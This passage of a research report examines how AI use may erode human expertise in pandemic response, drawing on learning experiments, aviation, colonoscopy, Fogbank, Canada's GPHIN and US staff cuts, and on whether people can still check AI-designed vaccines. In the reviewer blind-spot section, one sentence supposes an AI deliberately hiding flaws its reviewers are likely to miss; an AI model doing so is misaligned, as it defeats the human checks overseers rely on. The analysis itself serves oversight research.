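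KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without AI. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those who had practised without AI. This is strong evidence that the kind of help matters. It's also a reason not to judge students by their practice scores, because the hint-giving version more than doubled those scores without improving test results.

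Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 online participants in total. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and some people could use an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped almost twice as many.

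The screening in that experiment was flawed. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone's ability before providing the AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the gap was 13 points (76% against 89%).

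Most of the AI users in the second experiment had mainly asked for answers, and they did worst once the AI was gone. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people who never had AI. Again, participants chose how to use the AI. They also had little reason to try hard, because their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the AI.

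The evidence from logic puzzles is weaker. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people put six objects in order by following a set of rules. Everyone worked without AI at the start and end. In the 20 minutes between, some could give up a few points to have the AI reveal where an object belonged, with the number of points set either low or high.

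All three groups got faster with practice. By the end, people without AI were placing 1.95 more objects correctly per minute than at the start, compared with 1.66 more for those who paid a high price for AI help and 1.32 more for those who paid a low price. We would expect this pattern if easy help slowed learning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The three groups were equally accurate at the end, although the low-price group took longer. Wu and colleagues also found that AI users' scores during the middle phase were an inflated measure of how well they would do alone. A manager who saw only a team's work with AI could likewise overestimate how well the team would do without it.

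Some experiments have found no harm, or even a benefit. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an AI assistant raised their later test scores without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Participants who used the assistant to explain ideas gained the most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. In another experiment in the review, with 117 participants, ChatGPT improved people's essays but had no detectable effect on what they learned.

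Together, these experiments suggest that people learn less when AI does their thinking for them, but not that every use of AI harms learning.

### From minutes to years

Most of these experiments gave people AI for between 10 and 35 minutes, and even the Turkish students had only four sessions. Many researchers tested people as soon as the AI was gone. People don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes, so the volunteers in Liu's experiments had probably practised less or given up sooner. Experiments this short can't show whether the harm would build up over years of use or fade as people got used to working without AI again.

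Studies lasting more than a day are rare. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one in which people spent several weeks checking whether claims were true. AI made them more accurate while they were using it, but their accuracy on new claims immediately afterwards fell from week to week. Their accuracy before each session with AI didn't measurably improve. Checking claims is closer to outbreak analysts' work than solving fractions is, since much of their job is to check reports, but a few weeks is a small part of a career.

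The best evidence on long careers comes from aviation, where pilots have worked with automation for decades. In a 2014 study, Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots' manual flying skills had held up fairly well, but their thinking skills had declined more. Margondai and colleagues, who summarise the study, report that pilots were weak at keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. These findings partly support Bainbridge's warning about operators who have to take over from a machine. They also suggest that testing whether people can still carry out a procedure is a poor way to judge whether they can handle an emergency.

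Evidence from other technologies is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite a study in which people who relied on satellite navigation had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. They hypothesize that generative AI could be more harmful than calculators because it can take over reasoning as well as arithmetic.

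The evidence that AI can keep people from learning a skill (never-skilling) is stronger than the evidence that it makes them lose skills they already have (deskilling). Several randomised experiments show that people learn less when AI does the work. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of clinicians losing an established skill, the Polish colonoscopy study, and its findings are uncertain.

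Even so, nobody has shown that AI prevents trainees from becoming competent professionals. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of randomised trials, found that trainees detected more adenomas with AI, but none of the trials later tested them without it. An editorial on the veterans' study warns that AI could hide a trainee's lack of skill until the trainee has to work without it (reported in Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*).

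The less experienced Norwegian doctors did later work without AI. This was an average of 17 months after their first procedures in the study, yet their adjusted detection rate was about the same as at the start. AI may have slowed their learning, or they may already have reached their normal level. A group of trainees who never used AI would have helped settle this.

### Which pandemic skills are most at risk?

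Programming is the part of outbreak investigation that most resembles these experiments. Most of the field epidemiology fellows who used AI had it look for errors in their code. Shen and Tamkin think their programmers learned most from fixing errors, so fellows who leave this to AI may learn less about how their analyses work. But Shen and Tamkin's participants had 35 minutes. The fellows have two years and experienced supervisors, so those who let AI fix some errors still have many other chances to learn.

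Screening news for outbreaks is more like colonoscopy, because both involve searching through a lot of ordinary material for a few important signs. If software flags some articles as important, analysts may read the rest less carefully. The Norwegian results give some hope that analysts would recover their skill once the software was gone, but they might not have time during an outbreak.

Deciding what an unusual report means, as the WHO analyst did with the suspected cholera outbreak, is a different skill. It resembles a pilot's ability to work out what has gone wrong, the kind of thinking that faded most in the aviation study. Most fellows were probably still practising this skill in 2024, because they chose their own research questions. Editors who start from an AI assessment, as those at BEACON do, are more at risk of losing it.

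The comparison with calculators fits sequence analysis better. Laboratory scientists already use ordinary software to compare genomes, and they would still have it if AI became unavailable, so forgetting how to do the calculations by hand would matter little. They would still need to know which program to use, whether a surprising result came from a contaminated sample, and how confident to be in the answer. A newcomer who had always asked AI to choose the program and explain the result might struggle with all three.

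Skill loss in vaccine design is the hardest to judge from this evidence. Doctors perform so many colonoscopies that researchers can measure a change in their skill within months. Vaccine designers work on far fewer projects and may wait months to learn whether a design works, so a decline could go unnoticed for years, and they would have few chances to regain the skill quickly. The most important skill to monitor is choosing which part of an unfamiliar virus to target, because human judgment matters most there.

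The results from aviation are moderately encouraging for laboratory work. Someone who has grown cells or purified proteins for years can probably still do so after a break. If AI only suggests which experiments to run, scientists keep practising these manual skills. If robots also run the experiments, scientists lose that practice, and newcomers may never get it. Experienced staff might then still be able to follow a protocol but find it harder to work out why an experiment failed.

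## How do institutions lose expertise and factories, and is AI the cause so far?

An institution can lose an ability even if none of its staff forget anything, because people leave and nobody replaces them. This happened many times before AI could take over anyone's job, and those cases show how slow and expensive recovery can be. In pandemic response, the known causes of recent losses are budget cuts, reorganisations and political decisions. There is no good evidence yet that AI caused any of these losses, although it could make future ones harder to notice.

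### How a team runs down

Managers find it easy to cut a team that has nothing urgent to do. A vaccine plant without orders has little to show for its budget. If one of its specialists retires, leaving the post empty saves money and causes no visible harm that year. But the plant loses some of the specialist's tacit knowledge and has one fewer person who can teach newcomers. The plant's suppliers of special ingredients or equipment may also switch to other products or close.

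The plant can also lose its permission to operate. Regulators approve a vaccine together with the process and factory that produce it, so a new manufacturer must show that its version is safe and effective. A plant that reopens after ten years must meet the current rules, which may be stricter than those it followed before.

Suppose a plant has 40 specialists, loses 10% of those remaining each year, and hires nobody. It needs 20 specialists to operate without AI, or 10 with it.

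| Year | Specialists left | Can the plant run without AI? | Can it run with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 21 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 19 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 14 | No | Yes |
| 12 | 11 | No | Yes |
| 14 | 9 | No | No |

Without AI, the plant fails in year seven. If a new specialist takes five years to train and managers start hiring only when the plant fails, the first recruits are ready in year 12, when 11 of the original specialists remain. To avoid a gap, managers need to start hiring in year two, when the plant still has 32 specialists and seems to have plenty.

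With AI, the plant keeps running until year 14. But from year seven it can't run without AI, and nobody can tell this from the number of doses it produces. Staff in this example leave for reasons other than AI, but AI prevents the failure that would have prompted managers to start hiring.

These numbers are invented, and real staff leave less regularly. A whole generation may retire within a few years, or a plant with 30 specialists may stop production because the only person who understood one step has left.

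### The vaccine that took 15 years to replace

The US military lost its vaccine against adenovirus types 4 and 7 after using it successfully for decades. These viruses cause fever and respiratory illness, and they spread easily among recruits living close together. Before the vaccine, about 80% of recruits caught an adenovirus and 20% ended up in hospital, according to *Acute Respiratory Disease in US Army Trainees 3 Years after Reintroduction* (Clemmons, McCormic and colleagues, 2017). The military began routine vaccination in 1971, and illness fell sharply.

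Only one company, Wyeth, made the vaccine. It stopped production in 1994 and shipped its last doses in 1996. The military stretched its remaining stock by vaccinating recruits only in winter, until it ran out in 1999.

The effects began before then, in May 1997, when an epidemic started at Fort Jackson in South Carolina, the Army's largest basic training centre. Hendrix, Lindner and colleagues (1999) report in *Large, persistent epidemic of adenovirus type 4-associated acute respiratory disease* that it put more than 1,000 recruits in hospital and lasted until December, declining when vaccination resumed. They also note that measures other than vaccination had proved unreliable against these viruses, so the Army had no good fallback.

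The Army signed a contract with another company, Barr, in 2001, according to *The US Military Commitment to Vaccine Development*. American regulators licensed the new vaccine in March 2011, and the military resumed vaccination that autumn. It took five years after the last shipment to find a new manufacturer and another ten to get a licensed product.

Barr used Wyeth's original virus strains, according to *A Phase 1 Two-Arm, Randomized, Double-Blind, Active-Controlled Study*, a report on a later version of the vaccine. The vaccine's design had been used successfully for decades, and the military was ready to buy the product. But Barr still needed a working production process and new clinical trials, so an AI model that designed vaccines in seconds would have done little to shorten those ten years.

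Clemmons and colleagues cite an estimate that the outbreaks cost $10 million to $26 million a year in medical care and lost training. If that annual cost held for all 12 years without the vaccine, the total was roughly $120 million to $310 million. Vaccinating a recruit costs $150, compared with about $3,838 for each infection.

Eight service members with adenovirus infections died during the gap. *Adenovirus-associated Deaths in US Military during Postvaccination Period, 1999–2010* identifies no such deaths between 1975 and 1998, but notes that changes in surveillance and laboratory testing make the periods hard to compare. The evidence on illness is stronger. Between 2010 and 2014, the rate of respiratory illness at the Army's four training sites fell from 0.43 to 0.06 cases per 100 trainee-weeks, with substantial declines at every site.

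Officials would probably move faster in a pandemic. The military could tolerate the delay because adenovirus rarely kills healthy young adults. Companies developed and tested the first COVID-19 vaccine in less than a year, but they had working factories and experienced staff. The adenovirus case is better evidence of what happens when a country has one supplier and fails to keep it.

### Fogbank and the knowledge nobody wrote down

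The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, the weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented". A country could build them again, but that would be partly like inventing them for the first time.

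They summarised their historical evidence in The Independent. The physicists who planned the first atomic bomb thought the hard part would be producing enough uranium or plutonium. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel prize, told Edward Teller that the design work was too simple to justify joining the Los Alamos laboratory. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them on engineering problems that turned out to be much harder than the physicists had expected.

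The US government soon tested the argument by accident. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The plant that made Fogbank shut down in the 1990s, and the government dismantled most of the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, decided to make Fogbank again to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles.

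GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) explains that things went wrong because NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left. NNSA recognised this as one of the biggest risks to the programme and planned to build a new plant early, practise in a small surviving pilot plant, and consider substituting a material that was easier to make.

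NNSA didn't follow this plan well. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules, and the delay halved the time for relearning the process. NNSA stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003, when it moved the money to other weapons, and resumed the work the next year. It had dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, even though a review of its previous refurbishment programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

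In March 2007 NNSA found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead arrived in September 2008, a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. Of that, $22 million went to solving the production problems and $23 million to developing a substitute after all. The other $24 million kept a separate assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no warheads to assemble.

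A Los Alamos journal gave the technical explanation, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret*. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their Fogbank was purer than the original. But the warhead needed an impurity found in the original to work properly, so they had to change the process to put it back.

NNSA denies that it forgot how to make Fogbank. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it says the difficulties were normal for a new plant making a complex material, but concedes that losing experienced staff made the job harder. The Center, which favours arms reduction, argues elsewhere that GAO's findings point to terrible management rather than a lack of technical expertise.

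Both explanations are probably right. NNSA needed time to relearn the process because its experts had gone, and bad management wasted much of that time. The impurity is the best evidence that the records were incomplete, though the original workers may not have known that the impurity mattered. If so, even interviewing them before they retired might not have helped, and only continued production would have preserved the knowledge.

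Vaccine makers are less likely to have this much trouble. Regulators require them to keep detailed production records, and several companies may know how to make similar products, whereas secrecy restricts who can work on Fogbank. But many vaccines are made using living cells, which can respond to small changes in ingredients or handling. A company restarting production from documents could face a similar problem and would have to solve it during an outbreak.

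### Canada's outbreak-warning network

The case closest to pandemic response is the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), a Canadian government team that searches the world's news for signs of outbreaks. After criticism of Canada's preparations for COVID-19, the health minister appointed a panel to investigate the network. The panel published its findings in *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (Bloodworth, Breton and Gully, 2021).

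GPHIN had the equivalent of 16.4 full-time staff in 2010–11 and 10.9 in 2019–20, a fall of a third. The government cut two posts in 2012–13 under a programme to reduce the deficit. The Public Health Agency of Canada attributes later changes to shifting operational needs and staff leave.

The network also lost its technical adviser, who dealt with software problems and explained the analysts' needs to developers. The adviser left in 2017, and the agency didn't hire another. Analysts then had to help foreign users with technical problems, which they weren't qualified to do. Government engineers made hundreds of fixes to the software, but the agency installed none of them between autumn 2018 and the review in 2021, while analysts complained that the system was slow and sometimes crashed.

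GPHIN had also gone several years without control of its technology. By 2010 a private company owned the whole system, including the intellectual property, and improvements became slow and expensive. The agency got control back through a renewal project that cost 7.9 million Canadian dollars. Even afterward, one commercial news service supplied 84% of the articles that GPHIN collected.

In early 2019 managers decided that a vice-president had to approve GPHIN's alerts, but gave analysts no written instructions on how this would work. Bloodworth and colleagues report that the decision caused lasting distress and mistrust. They also found that some senior managers above GPHIN couldn't explain what the alerts were for. The managers had changed often over the previous five years, and some knew little about public health.

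Even so, GPHIN detected COVID-19 about as early as anyone. An analyst found a report of the outbreak at 10:30 p.m. on 30 December 2019. BlueDot, a private company, identified it the same day, as did ProMED, whose volunteers scan the news without AI. Bloodworth and colleagues saw no evidence that GPHIN could have found it earlier, and the analysts found none either when they searched their data from the previous months.

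The worse failure came after detection. Canada's Auditor General found that the first official risk assessments didn't consider whether the disease could cause a pandemic. The agency assigned these assessments to teams according to the disease or how it spread, so an unknown disease might not have a team. A programme that kept a medical officer on call had once filled this gap, but it no longer existed. This is a good reason to judge a country's independent capacity by whether anyone can act on its analysts' warnings, as well as by the analysts themselves.

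GPHIN is also a useful test of whether automation drives out staff, since it adopted machine learning in 2004. Over the next four years the agency recruited ten multilingual analysts to work with the new system. The decline came later, and the panel doesn't attribute it to automation. The team did, however, come to depend on the software, which cuts about 7,000 articles a day to 3,500 for people to review. Without it, the analysts would have to read twice as many or ignore half.

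### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

The losses in the United States have been much larger and faster. Former officials interviewed for *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 Washington Post story published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, describe a White House team of up to 30 people working on biosecurity at the end of Joe Biden's presidency. The team shrank quickly after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity.

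The White House also removed everyone from its pandemic preparedness office, then revived the office in spring 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. The National Security Council's health security unit closed, and reorganisations broke up the parts of the homeland security department and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats. The people who filled in at the White House included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time researcher from the think tank RAND and two CIA employees with little experience in the field.

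Health agencies lost staff too. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it would shrink from 82,000 employees to 62,000, with about 2,400 of the cuts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It wanted to save money and merge offices that did similar work. That August it began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines didn't protect well against respiratory infections like COVID-19 and flu, a claim that many vaccine researchers rejected.

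HHS told Axios that the United States "remains fully equipped to respond to emerging public health threats", and cited its handling of a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship and the Ebola emergency (Axios' *A convergence of biological risks*). A White House official told the Post that the administration was strengthening biosecurity rules that Biden's larger team had left inadequate, but didn't answer questions about the staff cuts.

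The official is right that a large staff doesn't guarantee good policy. But the administration's replacement for one of those rules, on screening orders for genetic material, was due in August 2025 and still hadn't appeared a year later. The outbreaks HHS cites were of Ebola and hantavirus, which are serious but familiar, and responding to them doesn't show that the government could organise a new vaccine for an unknown virus.

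Critics haven't tested that either. Paul Friedrichs, who ran the pandemic office under Biden, told the Post that the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared. SEJ's *Are We Ready for the Next Pandemic?* (2026), a guide for journalists, reaches a similar conclusion. These are informed judgments, but Friedrichs is defending an office he used to run, and most of the Post's other sources are anonymous. The staff losses are better established than their effect on a future response.

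Funding cuts are part of the cause, but federal biosecurity spending shrank less sharply than the White House team. According to an analysis by the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, spending peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in Trump's first year, with further cuts proposed. A government can therefore lose much of its expertise in coordinating a response while spending almost as much as before.

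### Was AI the reason?

None of these accounts describes AI taking over the lost jobs or gives AI as a reason for leaving them empty. AI is also unlikely to have replaced the White House team, because its staff coordinated federal agencies and advised senior officials, while the AI systems now used in pandemic response mostly search reports, write code and suggest molecules. The government revived the pandemic office when Ebola made it seem necessary again.

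The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to being an exception. In June 2025 it gave staff a generative AI assistant called Elsa, about two months after HHS announced that it would cut 3,500 FDA jobs. HHS had described the cuts as mainly administrative and promised to spare drug reviewers. Managers may have hoped that AI would help the remaining staff cope, but the timing alone doesn't show that AI was the reason for the cuts.

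AI could still become a reason not to rebuild lost capacity. The Pentagon is using it to analyse billions of changes to antibodies, in work that involves a former leader of Operation Warp Speed. OpenAI wants to give officials access to its biodefence model. A former senior HHS official told Axios that AI and biotechnology give the country a better chance against a pandemic than it had in 2020. The official may be right, but a budget office that believes this has less reason to pay for experts it would otherwise consider essential. This would be the "anticipatory disinvestment" that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

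### Separating AI from budget cuts

Agencies could start by recording why they leave each post empty. Budget requests and revised job descriptions would also show whether managers expected software to do the work. But stated reasons aren't fully reliable. A manager might not admit that AI had replaced people, or might cite AI as the reason for a cut made to save money, because AI sounds more modern.

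If AI caused the job losses, they should be greatest among people who translate articles, screen reports or write routine code, and the agency should still produce about as much as before. After a general budget cut, laboratory staff, field investigators and coordinators would probably lose their jobs too, and some work would stop. If funding returned and the agency rehired everyone except its translators, AI would be a much more likely explanation.

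Researchers could also compare agencies that faced similar cuts but used different amounts of AI. Suppose their budgets all fell by 20%, and those using AI lost 25% of their analysts while the rest lost 15%. AI might have caused the 10-point difference. But the staff losses might instead have led agencies to adopt AI, because an agency that has lost many analysts has a strong reason to use it. Researchers would need to know which happened first, and ideally some agencies would get the software earlier than others for reasons unrelated to staffing.

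Even good data may not trace a loss of expertise to a single cause. A budget cut could cause experts to leave, and AI could then keep the work going well enough that nobody replaced them. To detect this, researchers would have to track hiring for years after the cut and test whether the remaining staff could still work without AI.

Europe could collect some of this evidence through the pilot of ECDC's Epi+ platform, which starts in 2027. Before the platform arrives, agencies in the pilot countries could count their analysts and test how well they work without AI. They could then repeat both measurements every year and compare the results with those from countries that don't yet have the platform. This would be less convincing than a randomised trial, because the pilot countries may differ from the others in ways that affect staffing. But without measurements from before the platform starts,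 it will be much harder to work out what AI changed.

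## Could people still check AI-built defences after losing the expertise?

A country that lost its vaccine designers but kept its laboratories, trial sites and regulators could still test whether an AI-designed vaccine raised people's antibody levels and whether it caused common side effects. It would be worse at deciding which tests to run, and at noticing a serious flaw in a vaccine that had passed every test. If the remaining experts all relied on the same AI, they would probably miss many of the same flaws.

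### Checking results and checking reasons

Checking by result means testing what a product does, which people can do without knowing why the designer chose one protein over another. Laboratory staff measure whether antibodies from vaccinated animals stick to the virus, doctors watch volunteers for side effects, and factory workers test each batch for strength and contamination.

Checking by understanding means working out why a design should work, what could go wrong and which test would reveal it. The checker needs to know much of what a good designer knows, so a country that loses its designers also loses most of this ability.

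Checking by result also needs some of this understanding, because a test only measures what someone chose to measure. The remade Fogbank, for example, would have passed a purity test, but the warhead needed one of the original's impurities. Written procedures work well for familiar products, and a laboratory could probably test seasonal flu vaccines for years by following instructions from its retired experts. But with an unfamiliar virus or a new type of vaccine, someone has to decide what to add to the instructions.

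### One vaccine and its tests

pEVAC-PS is an experimental vaccine against the group of coronaviruses that includes the SARS and COVID-19 viruses. The University of Cambridge developed it with a spin-out company, DIOSynVax. The University of Southampton's *Southampton helps trial new ‘universal vaccine’ technology* (2026) describes its active ingredient as designed by AI, using machine learning.

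The scientific paper on the design, *A computationally designed antigen eliciting broad humoral responses against SARS-CoV-2* (Vishwanath, Carnell and colleagues, 2023), describes a less automated process. In June 2020, the researchers used software to build a family tree of the known viruses and generate a protein closely related to all of them. They then modified the protein using what scientists knew about three antibodies. Two attach to sites that are nearly the same across the viruses, and the third attaches to a site that varies a lot. In the version they chose, a sugar molecule covers the variable site so that the immune system concentrates on the shared ones. People therefore understood this design better than they might understand one from a newer AI model, but either kind would need much the same tests.

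| Question | Skill | Instrument | Reference material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do antibodies from vaccinated mice bind to the viruses' spike proteins? | Growing human cells that display each spike | Flow cytometer, which measures the glow of individual cells | Spike genes from four viruses, and blood from unvaccinated mice |
| Do the antibodies stop the virus entering cells? | Making pseudoviruses, safer viruses that carry the spike | Cell-culture laboratory | Standard antibody samples from a national institute |
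| Do they block the receptor that the virus attaches to? | Running an ELISA, an antibody test that changes colour | Plate reader | A WHO standard made from the blood of recovered COVID-19 patients |
| Does a batch made to pharmaceutical standards work? | Manufacturing DNA and vaccinating rabbits | Production plant and needle-free injector | The same standard antibody samples |
| Does the vaccine protect against infection? | Handling live virus and genetically engineered mice | High-containment laboratory | Stocks of two virus strains, and mice given a licensed vaccine |
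| Is it safe in people, and do their antibodies rise? | Running a trial and judging side effects | Clinical research unit | Each volunteer's blood from before vaccination |

A country could maintain all these skills without employing any vaccine designers, because laboratories use most of them for other work too. The reference materials are easier to neglect. Without a shared standard, two laboratories that get different results can't tell whether the difference comes from the vaccines or from their tests.

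Interpreting the results took more understanding. In the infection experiment, every vaccinated mouse survived, including those whose booster was the ordinary Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, so the experiment couldn't show whether the new booster was better. Vishwanath and colleagues suspected that four weeks between doses was too short to reveal a difference, so they vaccinated more mice, waited 20 weeks before the booster and compared their antibodies. In guinea pigs, an mRNA version of the vaccine produced no neutralising antibodies (ones that stop the virus infecting cells) against a recent COVID-19 variant. The researchers suspected that the dose was too low, and when they tried almost five times as much, the vaccine did produce them. Someone following a checklist might have recorded a pass for the mice and a failure for the guinea pigs without running either follow-up experiment.

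The trial plan, University Hospital Southampton's *Phase I Vaccine Study of pEVAC-PS* (2021), required similar judgments. One volunteer in each group would get the vaccine first, and staff would watch them for an hour and contact them the next day before vaccinating anyone else. If antibodies at least doubled in five of the first six volunteers, 12 more people would get the same low dose. If fewer responded, the next groups would get two to six times as much. Staff would also look for disease enhancement, in which a vaccine makes a later infection worse. This has happened with a few earlier vaccines, and someone had to know to include the check in the plan.

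The rule for choosing a dose counted antibodies that bind to either virus, whether or not they neutralise it, so a vaccine could meet the target without doing what its designers wanted. The trial eventually tested 39 people. Pharmaphorum's *First human trial backs AI-designed 'universal' vaccine* reports that the vaccine was safe but the immune response was "modest but variable", without "broad or robust neutralising activity".

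With hindsight, the animal data suggested that the DNA vaccine might work poorly in people who had already been vaccinated. It worked well in rabbits that had never had a coronavirus vaccine, but mice given it as a booster after the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine didn't produce neutralising antibodies against the original SARS virus. The people in the human trial had also already had COVID-19 vaccines, and their response was weak. A team with no designers would still have seen the weak response, but it might not have connected it with the mouse result or known what to change.

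### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

Important checks usually involve more than one person, so that one reviewer might catch what another misses. This works better when the reviewers are skilled and tend to make different mistakes.

Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of the flaws in a set of vaccine designs, and their mistakes are independent. Each misses 20% of the flaws, so 4% get past both. If each reviewer loses a fifth of that ability, each catches 64% and misses 36%, so 13% get past both. A one-fifth loss is close to the proportional fall in adenoma detection in the Polish colonoscopy study, whatever caused that fall.

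If the two reviewers rely on the same AI and miss exactly the same flaws, the second reviewer catches nothing new, and together they miss 36%. If their misses are only partly correlated, the share of flaws they both miss is *m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*), where *m* is the share each reviewer misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses.

| Each reviewer catches | Correlation between their misses | Flaws that both miss, per 1,000 |
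|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 40 |
| 64% | 0 | 130 |
| 64% | 0.5 | 245 |
| 64% | 1 | 360 |
| 80% | 1 | 200 |

Skilled reviewers who share a blind spot can do worse than weaker ones who don't. In an invented example with 1,000 flaws, two reviewers who each catch 80% but miss the same flaws let 200 through, while two independent reviewers who each catch only 64% let through about 130. Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, since they may have had the same teachers or read the same papers. The flaws in this example are honest mistakes, but an AI that hid flaws deliberately could choose the ones its reviewers were most likely to miss.

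### Do experts notice when AI is wrong?

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, would make reviewers' mistakes more alike. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest evidence of this bias among experts, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

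The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion they were shown was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. Experience therefore made little difference to accuracy unless the suggestion was wrong. A health agency whose experts had retired might likewise see no change in its reviewers' accuracy until the AI made a serious mistake.

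*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, also found that training strongly protected doctors against wrong AI advice. However, it included only 20 trainee radiologists, who read written cases rather than real scans.

Training doctors to evaluate AI output may not be enough to ensure they catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who got unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, while those who got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. Both scores are averages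 over all six cases, so the drop was probably larger in the three cases with errors.

Both experiments included far more errors than a good AI would make. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI help for pathologists examining lung samples. The AI made the pathologists more accurate overall, and its wrong answers led them into error in only 0.2% of readings. That low rate is weak evidence that people can catch an AI's mistakes, because people who always followed an AI that was wrong once in 500 cases would have the same rate.

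*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) comes closer to measuring this, because it recorded pathology experts' judgments before they saw the AI's advice. In 560 assessments, the experts switched to agree with the AI 67 times. Of those switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 (about 7% of all assessments) replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common but seemed to make the resulting errors larger, which would be a concern in an outbreak.

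Automation bias may be weaker in experts doing their normal jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies but not in four others. Many of the nine tested online workers who had little reason to care about the answer, while the other four all tested experts on realistic tasks. People also follow bad advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which bad advice made doctors less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from a human or an AI.

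The effort needed to disagree with an AI probably matters as much as expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Rejecting an AI's vaccine design takes much more work than relabelling data, especially if the reviewer has to explain the flaw and nobody can suggest an alternative.

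### Does practice with AI make people better checkers?

If people learned from the AI while checking its work, they might keep their skills or even improve them. The evidence so far is thin, but not encouraging. One example is the fact-checking study mentioned earlier, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), in which 67 participants discussed news items with a chatbot. By week four, their accuracy on new claims had fallen by 15.3%, mainly because they had become worse at spotting fakes.

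The study had no group that practised without AI, so tiredness, boredom or harder later items may explain the result. The chatbot was designed to persuade people of the right answer, not to teach them how to find it. Rani and colleagues also removed the six news items that their system had misjudged in advance, so participants had little chance to practise catching its mistakes, the skill a reviewer of AI-built defences would need most.

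*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* proposes a better test. Researchers would randomly assign people to practise checking claims with AI, practise without it, or do something unrelated. They would measure how much the AI helped while people had it, then test everyone on new claims without AI a week or two later. Suppose people scored 70% on the later test whether they had practised with or without AI, and 60% if they hadn't practised, and the AI had added 20 points while it was available. Those who practised with AI would have learned as much as those who practised without it, but they would lose the extra 20 points without the AI. The paper calls this "verification on loan".

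Other research suggests that good design could help. In one experiment the paper cites, people made better decisions on their own after an AI explained how its recommendation differed from the alternatives. Another found no loss of skill after AI helped people with a decision-making task. The results for people who asked only for hints in the fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues also suggest that design could help. Nobody has run the proposed test with vaccine reviewers or outbreak analysts.

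### How health agencies caught Google Flu Trends

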